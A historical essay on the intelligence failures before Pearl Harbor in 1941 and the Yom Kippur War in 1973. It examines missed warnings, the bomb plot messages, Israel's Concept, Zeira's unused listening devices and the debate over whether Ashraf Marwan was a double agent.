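The only explicit warning of an attack on Pearl Harbor came more than ten months before it happened. On 27 January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported a rumour that the Peruvian minister there had passed to the embassy. Grew (1941) wrote in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that Japan was said to be planning a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor in case of "trouble" with the United States. The minister had heard this from many sources, but commented that "the plan seemed fantastic". Stark forwarded the report to Kimmel and told him that he did not believe it.

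Stark had some reason for doubt. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who devised the attack, had first put the idea on paper only on 7 January. The rumour was remarkably good intelligence about a proposal that Yamamoto's superiors might well have turned down. Japan did not finally adopt the plan until the autumn, when the rumour was already old.

American officers had independently imagined the same attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an air attack on Pearl Harbor had been a standard scenario in the fleet's annual exercises since 1928. Three days before Grew's telegram, Navy Secretary Frank Knox wrote to the secretary of war that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet or its base. Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened* prints an extract in which Knox ranks bombing from the air as the top danger, followed by torpedo planes and then sabotage.

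Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who commanded army and navy aircraft in Hawaii, signed the most impressive forecast, the *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941), on 31 March 1941. They judged that the most likely and most dangerous attack on Oahu would be an air attack, launched from one or more carriers within 300 miles. They also judged that a dawn attack had "a high probability" of achieving complete surprise, whatever patrols the Americans were flying.

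Martin and Bellinger wanted to search the sea in every direction every day, but they had enough aircraft and crews to do so for only a very short period, so they proposed waiting until other intelligence pointed to a raid "within rather narrow time limits". They wrote in the same document that Japanese raiders might arrive with no warning from intelligence. Hawaii's defenders had correctly described the attack, but their plan for detecting it depended on someone else telling them roughly when it would come.

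### The grid of ships

On 24 September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. Writers about the attack often call this exchange the "bomb plot" messages, because a map of where each ship is anchored would help a pilot choose a target.

American intelligence decoded the messages but attached little importance to them. The consulate used a less secret code than Purple, so translators left its messages untranslated for up to two weeks. Tokyo was also asking about ships in the Panama Canal Zone, San Diego, Seattle and the Philippines. The American war plan had the fleet leaving Pearl Harbor as soon as war broke out, so officers in Washington assumed that the berths would be empty by the time any Japanese ships arrived.

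Nobody sent the messages to Kimmel, who later said they would have alerted him to the attack. The joint committee of Congress that investigated the disaster in 1945 and 1946 found that Washington should have considered what the messages meant and passed them to Hawaii (quoted in Piacine, *Pearl Harbor*, Air War College, 1997). That seems right, even though Japan's interest in other ports made the request look routine. A navy doesn't need to know where in the harbour each ship is if it only wants to know whether the fleet has sailed.

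### The war warnings and General Short

On 27 November Stark sent Kimmel and the naval commander in the Philippines a message that began, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." He told them to expect a Japanese move within days and to deploy defensively. He listed the likely targets as "either the Philippines, Thai or Kra peninsula or possibly Borneo" (quoted in Stobie, 2007, *More to the Story*). Stobie, an American naval officer, defends the message on the grounds that Japan attacked all of these places within about a week. The message forecast the war well but gave Kimmel no reason to think his own base was in danger.

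Kimmel thought the fleet was already on a war footing. According to Slackman, he alerted his battleships at sea but did not tell Bellinger about the warning. Bellinger had proposed searching the ocean when intelligence pointed to a raid, but he never heard that Washington expected war within days, and he flew no extra patrols.

In a separate message the same day, the War Department told Short that "hostile action" was possible at any moment and that the United States wanted Japan to commit the first overt act. It also told him to carry out reconnaissance and report what he had done. Army intelligence warned him that day to expect subversion, and on the 28th the War Department told him to take precautions against sabotage. Short replied that he had alerted his forces against sabotage. His reply did not address reconnaissance, but nobody in Washington told him that he had misunderstood.

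Short knew that an air raid was possible. According to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Critical Period*, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had written to him in February that the real perils were sabotage and a surprise raid by air and submarine. In August a Honolulu newspaper ran the headline "General Short Sees Danger of Oahu Air Raid". But by late November the messages addressed to Short mentioned sabotage and not a surprise raid, and his intelligence staff worked almost entirely on internal security.

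Short also lacked information that might have changed his mind. Frank writes in *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference* that navy analysts lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers after 17 November, and that Kimmel did not tell Short for security reasons. So Short had his planes parked in rows, which made them easy to guard but also easy for Japanese pilots to hit. His anti-aircraft guns were not in position or had their ammunition locked away.

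### The morning of 7 December

At 6:30 a.m. lookouts on a supply ship saw a small submarine near the harbour entrance and alerted the destroyer *Ward*. Within minutes the *Ward* sank it and reported the attack by radio. The duty officer at fleet headquarters asked for confirmation instead of sounding a general alarm. Martin and Bellinger had written in March that a single submarine attack might mean a larger force was nearby, probably with a carrier.

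At 7:02 two privates at the Opana radar station in northern Oahu saw the largest echo they had ever seen, which came from the first wave of 183 Japanese aircraft. They telephoned the army's air information centre at about 7:15, when the planes were 88 miles away. Only two men were on duty there, and one of them, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, had come for training. Tyler knew that some American B-17 bombers were due from the mainland on nearly the same bearing, and he took no action. The privates did not tell him that their echo meant at least fifty planes, and he did not tell them that he was expecting only about a dozen.

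Frank thinks a working information centre should have put the ships on full alert at least twenty minutes before the attack. Crews needed eight to ten minutes to man their guns and close the watertight doors at sea, and perhaps twice that in harbour. The army's guns and fighters would probably not have been ready when the attack began. A correct reading of the radar would have saved lives but would not have stopped the attack.

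### Wohlstetter's argument

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) wrote in *Pearl Harbor*, the book behind the terms signal and noise, that the attack was "presaged by a mass and variety of signals", and rejected the idea that Washington had simply known too little. The important signals were in different offices, and secrecy and bureaucracy kept anyone from putting them together.

Each signal could also mean several things. Japan might have been burning its codes because it was about to attack the United States, or because it was about to attack the British and expected the Americans to break off relations. Its carriers might have gone silent because they were at sea under orders not to use their radios, or because they were in port and had less need of them. Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, assumed they were still in home waters, according to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*.

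People interpreted the evidence to fit what they already expected. Layton recalled about fifty reports that Japan was going to invade Russia, and Stark predicted such an invasion three times between July and October. Many sightings of Japanese convoys heading for Southeast Asia followed. These were real, and Japan did attack there, so they were noise only for someone trying to work out whether it would also attack Hawaii. Senior American officials also believed that Japan could not mount offensives in widely separated places at once, so stronger evidence of an attack in Southeast Asia made Hawaii seem safer.

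This rested on a misjudgment of what Japan would dare to do. Slackman quotes Wohlstetter's finding that American and Japanese planners made identical estimates of the risks Japan would run. The Americans wrongly assumed that Japan would not accept those risks, much as Stalin assumed that Hitler would not choose a war on two fronts. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Thomas Schelling called this kind of failure "a poverty of expectations". In the extracts at SKMurphy, he calls the disaster "a supremely ordinary blunder" and points out that a force meant to deter an enemy can also become a target. Roosevelt had kept the fleet in Hawaii to deter Japan and thought that withdrawing it would look weak.

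Wohlstetter concluded that better analysis could not remove this uncertainty, and that defences must therefore work without a reliable warning. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* gave American planners much the same advice in 2024. But staying ready takes up people and training time. Martin and Bellinger calculated that Hawaii could keep a quarter or an eighth of its aircraft ready at two to four hours' notice without much harm to training. Having every plane ready within minutes would take all hands and could not last long. On 7 December the radar gave less than an hour's warning, so the readiness Hawaii could sustain would have left most of its fighters on the ground. Other precautions were easier and did not require anyone to predict the attack. Short could have kept the radar centre open longer and the ammunition unlocked, and Kimmel could have sent the naval officers the centre needed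 to tell friendly planes from hostile ones.

### Was the information there at all?

Some scholars think that Wohlstetter overrated the evidence. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl compares failures of warning with successes and disputes the view that warnings usually get lost in noise. He argues that success depends on precise tactical intelligence and on leaders willing to act on it. The Americans lacked such intelligence before Pearl Harbor. Japan changed its ships' call signs on 1 November and again on 1 December, and its shore stations sent false radio traffic. While the strike force sailed towards Hawaii in radio silence, navy analysts wrongly placed a carrier division in the Marshall Islands. The carriers' location would have been the best possible clue, but analysts could not have found it in the files they had.

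Ford's article allows a rough test of the two views. Ford, a CIA officer, wrote a fictional version of the intelligence estimate that Washington might have produced on 4 December 1941 if its agencies had pooled their information. At least one American officer really knew each alarming item in it. Yet most of the agencies in the estimate still judge an attack on American targets unlikely. A minority sees at least an even chance of attacks on the Philippines and Hawaii, and all agree to send the Pacific commanders an unusually urgent alert.

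Ford already knew the outcome, so even the minority's odds may be too high. The exercise suggests that Dahl is right about prediction, because the evidence did not show that Hawaii was the likely target. The joint committee went too far when it suggested that more imaginative officials would have seen the base as a likely target. But Wohlstetter's point about scattered evidence still matters, because a commander does not need to think an attack is likely before unlocking the ammunition. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* mathematically models the analyst's choice between raising the alarm and waiting for more evidence.

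### The commanders

Another objection is that blaming noise excuses people who did their jobs badly. The first official inquiries blamed Short and Kimmel, who both lost their commands. Army and navy inquiries in 1944 put more of the blame on Washington. In 1946 the joint committee decided that the two men had made "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty", and faulted the War Department for not correcting Short. Piacine thinks intelligence did well enough, and blames poor leadership and a confused chain of command. *Pearl Harbor and Midway (2016)* also stresses the role of individuals, and contrasts the disaster with the American victory at Midway six months later.

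This criticism is fair for some of the failures. A reasonable officer could have missed the meaning of the grid or guessed wrong about the carriers. It is harder to excuse leaving a trainee in charge of the radar centre ten days after a message that war was possible at any moment. Frank considers the failure to use that last morning's warnings the most damning charge against Short and Kimmel, though he thinks they were treated unfairly in most other respects.

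In the Philippines, a different pair of commanders had much better warning and did no better, which suggests that the trouble went well beyond Short and Kimmel. The American command there had its own machine for decoding MAGIC, and the war warning had named the islands. Japan attacked nine hours after Pearl Harbor, and although General Douglas MacArthur had known about the war for hours, the Japanese still destroyed much of his B-17 force.

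### An unexpected target or a refused warning?

No assessment naming Pearl Harbor as a target ever reached Roosevelt, though the attack is often used as an example of leaders ignoring a warning. On 27 November, Marshall and Stark sent him a list of places Japan might attack, which included the Burma Road, Thailand, Malaya, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and the Pacific provinces of Russia, but not Hawaii. Marshall later testified that, as far as he could recall, they had not anticipated an attack there. After visiting the base in December, Knox wrote in his *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President* that neither commander in Hawaii had thought such an attack at all likely.

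Some writers, including the historian Harry Elmer Barnes, have claimed that Roosevelt knew about the attack and let it happen to bring the country into the war. Slackman found no document or testimony that supports this claim, and most historians reject it because its proponents infer a plot from the fact that the attack solved a political problem for Roosevelt.

Some officials below the top leadership did reject accurate intelligence. On 1 December naval intelligence drafted a report that listed Hawaii among several places Japan might attack. It never went out, because the navy's War Plans Division demanded changes that its drafters would not accept. Navy headquarters also discarded accurate reports from officers in East Asia on Japan's new Zero fighter and oxygen-driven torpedo, because it thought such weapons were beyond Japanese abilities. Contempt for Japan was common even among experts.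 The naval writer Fletcher Pratt reported in 1939 that all observers thought the Japanese were poor pilots, and suggested an inner-ear defect as one explanation. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article for the CIA, Northridge likewise blames national stereotypes and wishful thinking.

The weapons reports are the best evidence here about unwelcome advice. They were true and came from people in a position to know, but headquarters rejected them because they contradicted a low opinion of the enemy. However, they contained no warning of an attack, so we cannot tell from this case whether Roosevelt would have believed a clear warning about Hawaii.

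Such a warning would certainly have competed with other forecasts. Colonel Rufus Bratton, the army's intelligence chief for the Far East, had predicted that war would begin on 30 November, and lost credibility when it didn't. On 27 November Stanley Hornbeck, a leading State Department expert on East Asia, offered odds of five to one against war with Japan by 15 December. Short said that Washington's repeated alerts had made an immediate war seem less likely to him.

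On the last morning, though, Marshall got a striking new signal and acted on it. In a decoded message, the Japanese government told its ambassador to deliver its final reply at exactly 1 p.m. in Washington, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. Marshall did not know what would happen at that hour, but as soon as he saw the message he ordered a warning to the Pacific commanders. The army's radio link to Hawaii was down, so the officer in charge sent the warning by Western Union, a commercial telegraph company, even though the navy's circuits were working. The warning reached Short after the attack.

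## Israel's "Concept" and the Yom Kippur War of 1973

Unlike the Americans in 1941, the Israelis in 1973 had a copy of the enemy's war plan. They also had aerial photographs of the armies on their borders and a spy close to the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, few intelligence agencies have had so much valuable information about an enemy before a battle.

Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967, so its front lines ran along the Suez Canal and across the Golan. About 80 per cent of its soldiers were reservists, who needed roughly two days to mobilise and reach the front. Until they arrived, the small regular army would have to hold both fronts alone, so Israel's defence plans depended on getting a warning in time.

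### The Concept and its source

The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the failure, described the Concept as two beliefs held by Israeli intelligence officers. The first was that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and in particular to paralyse the Israeli air force by attacking its main airfields. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt. Under these beliefs, even a very large Syrian build-up was not a sign of war as long as Egypt lacked this air power.

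The commission's version of the Concept rested on good secret information about Egyptian thinking, not only on contempt for the Arabs. People often describe the Concept more loosely, as the belief that the Arab states would not start a war they were bound to lose. Many Israelis did believe this after their quick victory in 1967, and Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later said of the Arabs that "we scorned them".

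Much of that information came from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and later a close adviser to Sadat. Marwan approached the Mossad in London in 1969 or 1970. It paid him £50,000 a meeting. He usually brought documents, which over the years included the Egyptian army's order of battle and its plan for crossing the canal. He reported that Sadat would not attack without Arab partners or before the Soviet Union had supplied long-range bombers and Scud missiles. Sadat wanted the bombers to destroy Israeli planes on the ground, and the missiles to threaten Tel Aviv so that Israel would not bomb Cairo.

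This was probably true when Marwan reported it, but Sadat then changed his plan. During 1972 he settled on a smaller war, in which the army would cross the canal and take a strip about ten kilometres deep. It would stay under the cover of its Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, so it would no longer need to destroy the Israeli air force first. According to Brookings' *The fog of certainty*, Sadat thought that holding some territory for only a few days would be enough to make the superpowers intervene and force both sides to negotiate.

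After April 1973 Marwan, the best source for the Concept, told the Mossad that Sadat now considered the anti-aircraft missiles sufficient, which meant the Concept was out of date. Zamir later said he had passed on information about the new strategy, but Eli Zeira, the head of AMAN, denied it.

On the day of the attack, Egypt still lacked the air power that the Concept required for war. The Soviet Union had delivered Scuds in August, but they were not yet ready for use. AMAN could have checked Egypt's weapons every week and found this condition unmet each time, but it was wrong to think that Sadat still cared about it.

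### The alarms of December 1972 and spring 1973

In November 1972, Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire on the canal at the end of December and then prepare for something bigger. Prime Minister Golda Meir called a consultation on 1 December, where Zeira said the chance of the Egyptians trying to cross the canal was "close to zero". He thought small raids were more likely, but still improbable.

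The others were less sure, according to the minutes described in the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. David Elazar, the chief of staff, accepted the estimate but wanted to prepare anyway, because "Sadat can do illogical and stupid things". He also raised the possibility of a joint Egyptian and Syrian attack. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, expected Egypt to renew the fighting in early 1973, though only with local shooting. Zamir expected "a small war" and did not think it would involve the whole canal.

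When the full government met two days later, Zeira said that opening fire would be illogical for Egypt. Several ministers, including those for tourism, religious affairs and health, objected to relying so much on logic. The religious affairs minister, Zerah Warhaftig, suggested that Egypt's actions might be very logical in the long run, which was close to the truth. Meir said of war: "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." She also recognized that Sadat might attack together with Syria to break the diplomatic stalemate. But in the following weeks the Israelis learned that Sadat had shelved the plan.

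Marwan warned of war again in April 1973, telling Zamir that it would begin in mid-May and that Libyan and Algerian aircraft were on their way to Egypt. Under the Concept, Egypt was waiting for long-range planes like these, so even an officer who fully believed in it had reason to worry. Zeira still thought war very unlikely. The army called up some reserves and moved a few units forward, and no war came.

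Zeira had correctly predicted that there would be no war in May, but for the wrong reason. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Yom Kippur War*, he thought Sadat feared the consequences of a war, but it emerged years later that Sadat had stood down because President Hafez al-Assad of Syria wanted to wait for Soviet weapons. Nobody in Israel could tell in May which explanation was right, since either would have led to a quiet month. Zeira's superiors became less willing to challenge him, as often happens after a false alarm. When the Egyptian exercise ended, much of the artillery and the bridging equipment stayed near the canal.

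### King Hussein's visit

On the evening of 25 September 1973, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse north of Tel Aviv to see Meir. Jordan was still officially at war with Israel, but he and Meir had met many times. Hussein had recently met Sadat and Assad in Cairo, and he told Meir that the two leaders would not accept the existing situation much longer. He also passed on a report from "a very, very sensitive source in Syria" that the Syrian army had moved into "pre-jump positions" under cover of an exercise.

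Meir asked whether Syria might act without Egypt. Hussein said he did not think so and believed the two would cooperate. For the Concept, this was the most important thing he said that night, because AMAN could dismiss a threat from Syria alone but would have to reassess Egypt before dismissing a threat from both countries.

Historians and participants have argued about the meeting since 1993, when Israeli newspapers reported that Hussein had explicitly warned Meir of an attack and she had ignored him. Zeira supported this version, which shifted the blame from him to her. Hussein, who did not want other Arabs to see him as a traitor, said he first learned of the war while riding his motorcycle through Amman on 6 October. He seems to have given Meir a fairly strong strategic warning, but not a tactical one. In the transcript that Ynet quotes, he says of the Syrian deployment that nobody knows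 whether it has any particular significance, "but I have my doubts". He gave no date and could hardly have known one. Marwan later told Zamir that Sadat chose 6 October on the day of the meeting.

A Jordan specialist from AMAN, Lieutenant Colonel Zussia Keniezer, was listening from another room. Reuven Hazak, who ran security for the meeting, recalled an intelligence officer jumping from his seat and saying "War!" Keniezer told his superior, AMAN's head of research Aryeh Shalev, that the king meant there would be war with both Egypt and Syria. Shalev called him an alarmist.

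Meir telephoned Dayan around midnight, and the next day Dayan discussed the warning with Zeira, Shalev and others. They judged it vague and probably guesswork. Israeli pilots had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft on 13 September, so the officers thought that at worst Syria was planning a limited act of revenge. According to Ynet, the link with Egypt disappeared from the discussion. Meir left for Strasbourg that morning and went on to Vienna because Arab gunmen had attacked a train carrying Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union. She returned on 2 October or, by Ynet's account, the 3rd.

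Dayan thought war unlikely too, but he visited the Golan on 26 September and ordered reinforcements from the 7th Armoured Brigade. The rest of the brigade followed on 5 October. Together they doubled Israel's tank strength there and, according to Brookings, saved the army on the Golan. Dayan took this precaution without believing the warning, because moving some tanks was a small burden compared with losing the heights.

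### An exercise on the canal

Egypt announced a large exercise, Tahrir 41, for 1 to 7 October. Under this cover it called up reserves, cancelled leave and moved ammunition to the front, as it would have done for a realistic exercise like those of earlier years. The deception was convincing partly because the Egyptian soldiers believed it. After the war the Israelis questioned 4,000 prisoners and found only one who had known on 3 October that the attack would come on the 6th. About 95 per cent had learned of it on the morning of the attack.

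Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the command responsible for the canal, argued in reports on 1 and 3 October that the Egyptian exercise was camouflage for a real attack. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, agreed with AMAN's estimate that it was only an exercise. He did not pass the reports on, so nobody at headquarters saw them before the war.

The intelligence chiefs of the navy and of the command on the Syrian border also thought that the Arab armies were preparing for war. They saw fewer secret sources than AMAN's researchers did, which may have helped them because they had to judge the deployments mainly on what they could see. Aviezer Yaari, who headed AMAN's Syrian branch, warned days before the war that an attack was coming. According to Ynet's *Aviezer Yaari, IDF general rebuked over Yom Kippur War warning*, he received a reprimand for contradicting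 the official assessment.

Meir met Dayan and a few other ministers and officials on 3 October. Zeira was ill, so Shalev spoke for AMAN. Nobody had invited Zamir. Shalev described the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and reminded Meir that AMAN had been right in May. The photographs of the Golan showed 850 Syrian tanks near the front, up from 250 in May, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. Shalev attributed the Syrian build-up mainly to fear of an Israeli attack after the air battle. At the end Meir shook his hand and thanked him for calming her down.

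Each explanation was reasonable by itself, but AMAN needed both to be true at once, with Egypt holding its largest exercise by coincidence in the same week that Syria was most afraid of Israel. A joint attack would account for both build-ups. AMAN had little reason to compare these possibilities because it had already concluded that Egypt would not attack, and it used that conclusion to explain Syria's build-up.

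### The last day

On the night of 4 October, Soviet aircraft began flying the families of Soviet advisers and diplomats out of Egypt and Syria. This was much harder to explain as part of an exercise. According to Israel National News, Zeira told a meeting of the General Staff on 5 October that he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in the two countries. He called the evacuation the most serious problem with his view, but still did not expect Egypt and Syria to attack. Some Israeli officers wondered whether the Arabs had quarrelled with Moscow.

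At 4:45 that afternoon, AMAN received an urgent message reporting that Syria had explained the departures by saying that it and Egypt intended to go to war with Israel. In *Declassified*, Gross uses the released papers to describe what happened next. AMAN held the message back and did not distribute a report based on it until 6:35 the following morning. An officer recalled hearing that Zeira had ordered the delay. Zeira told the Agranat Commission that he did not remember doing so. He suggested that he might have been waiting for more important messages, and that AMAN had not thought this one added anything to its assessment. The message, however, flatly contradicted that assessment.

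Zeira told the General Staff that day that the probability of war was "lower than low". Elazar did not rely completely on this estimate. According to *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019), Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines. But he did not ask for a general call-up of the reserves.

Marwan had contacted the Mossad from Paris, using the code word for war, and Zamir flew to London to meet him on the evening of 5 October. Zamir then called home, prompting Meir's military secretary to wake her at 3:50 a.m. on 6 October, and a telegram with the details followed. According to the full text, in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, Egypt and Syria would attack together that day "towards evening". Marwan put the chance at 99 per cent because Sadat might still change his mind. He described the bombardment, the bridges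 and the ten-kilometre strip. When Zamir reminded him of an earlier report that a war might grow out of a large exercise, Marwan answered that this was exactly what was happening.

Zamir also asked why Egypt would start a war now. Marwan agreed it made no sense, but said Sadat meant to fight and this was not a political trick. Zeira had used the same lack of logic as evidence that war would not come. Marwan added that the Egyptians were surprised by how little Israel had reacted to their preparations. He thought publishing the plan might still prevent the attack, and Zamir recommended considering it, but Israel did not try it.

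The telegram did not give an exact hour, but the Israeli army expected the attack at 18:00, the time in the Egyptian war plans that Marwan knew. Syria had wanted to attack earlier in the day, and on 3 October the two allies compromised on 14:00. Marwan had not heard about the change.

Meir responded to the call by saying "I knew that this would happen", according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. At a meeting shortly after 8 a.m., Elazar asked for a large mobilisation and a pre-emptive air strike, while Dayan wanted to call up fewer men and opposed the strike. Meir chose the larger mobilisation but rejected the strike, because she expected to need American help and did not want the United States to think that Israel had started the war.

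The cabinet was still discussing what to do when the sirens sounded at about 14:00. On the Golan, 1,400 Syrian tanks attacked an Israeli force that had 177. Along the canal, about 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts faced five Egyptian infantry divisions. Meir said several times that day that she was angry to have been surprised after all. Israel pushed both armies back and had troops west of the canal by the end of the war, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers had died.

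### What the Agranat Commission found

The commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. First, AMAN's officers had held stubbornly to the Concept after it had become obsolete. Second, Zeira had promised the army that he could always warn it of an all-out war in time for an orderly call-up of the reserves. Third, AMAN had received many reports of an attack in the last days but had explained the Egyptian deployment as an exercise and the Syrian one as defensive.

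The commission recommended removing Zeira and Shalev from their intelligence posts. It also held Elazar responsible and recommended ending his appointment. It said he should have asked for a partial mobilisation at the start of the week and a large one no later than Friday morning, even though the enemy's intentions were still unclear. The four-hour error did further damage because the army was still deploying its regular forces on the canal when the attack began.

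The commission did not fault Dayan, since he had taken the precautions that his military advisers recommended, and it praised Meir for ordering the mobilisation. Elazar resigned, complaining that the commission had not judged him and Dayan "according to the same criteria". His complaint had some merit, since Dayan was a former chief of staff who had seen much of the same evidence, and on the last morning he wanted to call up fewer men than Elazar did. But the commission had declined to rule on ministers' political responsibility. According to Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*, the justice minister told his colleagues that the report did not clear Meir and Dayan of that responsibility. Meir soon resigned, and the government fell.

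Zeira rejected part of the commission's case. He said that he had promised Meir on 18 April 1973 to warn of preparations for war, not of the enemy's intentions. He argued that judging the intentions of foreign leaders was a job for the government as much as for army officers. Zeira didn't act on this view of what intelligence can do, though it is a reasonable one. He gave the government firm estimates of what Sadat would do, from "close to zero" in December 1972 to "lower than low" on the last day. He reported the preparations but told his superiors that they didn't mean war.

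### The promise and the "special means"

The promise of a timely warning did as much harm as the Concept. A government can believe that war is unlikely and still protect itself in case it is wrong. The promise made this protection seem unnecessary, because Israel could put off the expense of mobilising until the warning came. The army therefore had no detailed plan for its regular forces to stop a full attack on both fronts without the reserves, as the Agranat Commission found.

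Because of the promise, leaders also took each day without a warning from AMAN as further evidence that there was no cause for alarm. They found silence from a secret set of listening devices, known as the "special means of collection", especially reassuring.

Much about the devices is still secret. In Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, the journalist Howard Blum describes battery-powered devices attached to buried telephone and cable lines outside Cairo. Israeli operators could switch them on remotely and hear both the calls and the conversations in the rooms around the telephones. Replacing the batteries would have meant sending commandos into Egypt, and using the devices too often might have led the Egyptians to find them. In May 1973 the devices helped show that the Egyptian activity was only an exercise. After that, senior officials, some of whom called the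 devices Israel's "insurance policy", believed they could count on them for at least 48 hours' warning.

Only Zeira could order them activated. In the first week of October several of his subordinates, including the officer in charge of collection and the commander of the signals intelligence unit, asked him to do so. He refused, partly because he feared losing the sources and partly because he did not expect a war. Elazar later said he had asked Zeira twice that week whether all the sources were in use, and that Zeira had said yes. On 5 October Dayan asked whether there was anything unusual on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira answered, "Totally quiet."

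Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of war. He also believes that the devices would pick up signs of a coming war nine times out of ten and would never give a false alarm. When he hears that the lines are quiet, he should lower his estimate to about 4 per cent. But if the devices are switched off without his knowledge, the quiet is not evidence of anything, and he will have reasoned correctly from what he was told to 4 per cent when his estimate should have stayed at 30.

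Zeira denied misleading anyone. Shortly before the fortieth anniversary of the war, he said he had a document from the operator showing that the devices had run for more than nine hours, until 11 a.m. on Friday 5 October, without picking up anything important. The historian Yigal Kipnis also found a record of the lines the devices had monitored. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated the devices, insisted that this was only a technical check and that it had ended at least three hours before Zeira answered Dayan. If Zeira was right, his answer was true for that morning but still misleading about the rest of the week, when Elazar wrongly thought the devices were working.

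Nobody knows whether the devices would have revealed the attack if Zeira had turned them on earlier. Kipnis thinks they would not have, because the Egyptians knew that the Israelis were listening and sent the final orders on paper in envelopes. The prisoners' ignorance supports his view. Noam Shapira, who collected signals intelligence on Egypt, thought people had greatly exaggerated the devices' importance and that there was enough evidence of war without them. But Uri Naaman, then a young intelligence officer, recalled that when the devices finally came on, they confirmed that Egypt was preparing for a real war.

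Zeira told the Agranat Commission that the devices were his own insurance in case his researchers were wrong. Yet he left them unused partly because he was confident in the researchers, so their estimate never faced the one test he trusted to correct it. This was harmful regardless of what the devices could have heard. When asked why he had not consulted Elazar about the decision, Zeira replied that he did not usually take matters within his own authority to his superiors.

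### Who dismissed the warning?

Zeira controlled some of what his superiors knew about how AMAN had gathered its evidence. Bar-Joseph thinks he deliberately let them believe that the listening devices were on. Zeira's motives are hard to prove, but the effect on Elazar is fairly clear from Elazar's own testimony.

AMAN was also the only Israeli body that assessed intelligence for the government, while the Mossad collected reports and passed them on. Meir described this arrangement to her ministers in April 1974 and said that the problem had been the assessment of the reports, not a conflict between them. By 5 October 1973, five of AMAN's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought that war was certain or highly likely, but the people who read its assessments did not know this. Some of the silence was voluntary. Ephraim Lapid, an officer in the collection department, recalled meetings under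 Shalev where participants were asked whether anyone disagreed and nobody raised a hand.

Meir was more doubtful than her experts, but she had only one official assessment and she followed it. Stalin, by contrast, received reports from several competing services and rejected the accurate ones himself. Meir's scepticism in December 1972 did not give her a way to tell when a possible war had become likely. Her deputy, Yigal Allon, later said that she was used to thinking that the people around her knew their job, and that she regretted not calling up the reserves a day earlier.

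Zeira's role as gatekeeper does not explain everything, since Hussein spoke to Meir directly and Dayan could see the photographs of the Syrian tanks. Dayan later told the American ambassador that he had felt "utter contempt" for the fighting ability of the Arab armies, so Zeira was telling him something he already believed. Brookings describes a small circle of officials who kept confirming one another's assumptions. The Americans might have offered a second opinion, but they mostly trusted the Israelis. On 30 September the CIA passed on another report from Hussein that five Syrian divisions were ready to attack, and the Israelis told the CIA not to worry.

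Kipnis puts more of the blame on politics. An Israeli election was weeks away, and he argues that Dayan, with Meir's support, expected Sadat to wait for a new round of secret diplomacy. In Kipnis's view, this expectation guided their decisions more than AMAN's estimates did. That would help to explain why two experienced politicians accepted such a confident forecast so readily. It does not explain why Elazar held back, since he had no such hopes and had doubted AMAN's estimate since 1972. He seems to have done so at least partly because he thought the devices would warn him.

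Meir and Dayan also limited the discussion to a few people. Meir did not convene the full cabinet between her return from Vienna and the morning the war began. Moshe Kol, the tourism minister, had warned in December 1972 against trusting too much in logic. He did not hear that war might be coming until noon on 6 October, two hours before it began.

### Was Marwan a double agent?

After the war, Zeira came to argue that Marwan had worked for Egypt all along. On this theory, Egypt used him to plant the Concept, and his final warning came too late and gave the wrong hour. That would make AMAN the victim of a brilliant deception that the Mossad had let in. Zeira promoted the theory to journalists. *The intelligence chief who went fishing in the cold*, a journal article on the affair, recounts that an arbitrator ruled in 2007 that he had leaked Marwan's identity to them. Marwan died that June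 in a fall from his London balcony, and the British police never established whether it was murder or suicide.

The theory has respectable supporters. In September 2025 the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman concluded that Marwan had deceived Israel as part of an Egyptian plan, according to Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report*. An article from the Israeli research centre ICGS reaches the same conclusion, citing Shlomo Gazit, Zeira's successor at AMAN, among others. Egypt gave Marwan a hero's funeral, and President Hosni Mubarak called him a patriot.

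The Mossad investigated Marwan repeatedly and decided each time that he was genuine. Bar-Joseph wrote a book defending that view, and the CIA's review of it, *The Angel*, calls the argument convincing. In Brookings' *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy*, Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, accuses Zeira of smearing Marwan to excuse AMAN's negligence. In December 2026, the Egyptian news site Masrawy reported an interview in which Mohamed Rashad, a former deputy head of Egyptian intelligence, said that the information about the attack was true and that there had been no deception. He said Israel mobilised because of the information, and some of those troops took part in the counter-attack on the Egyptians at the canal.

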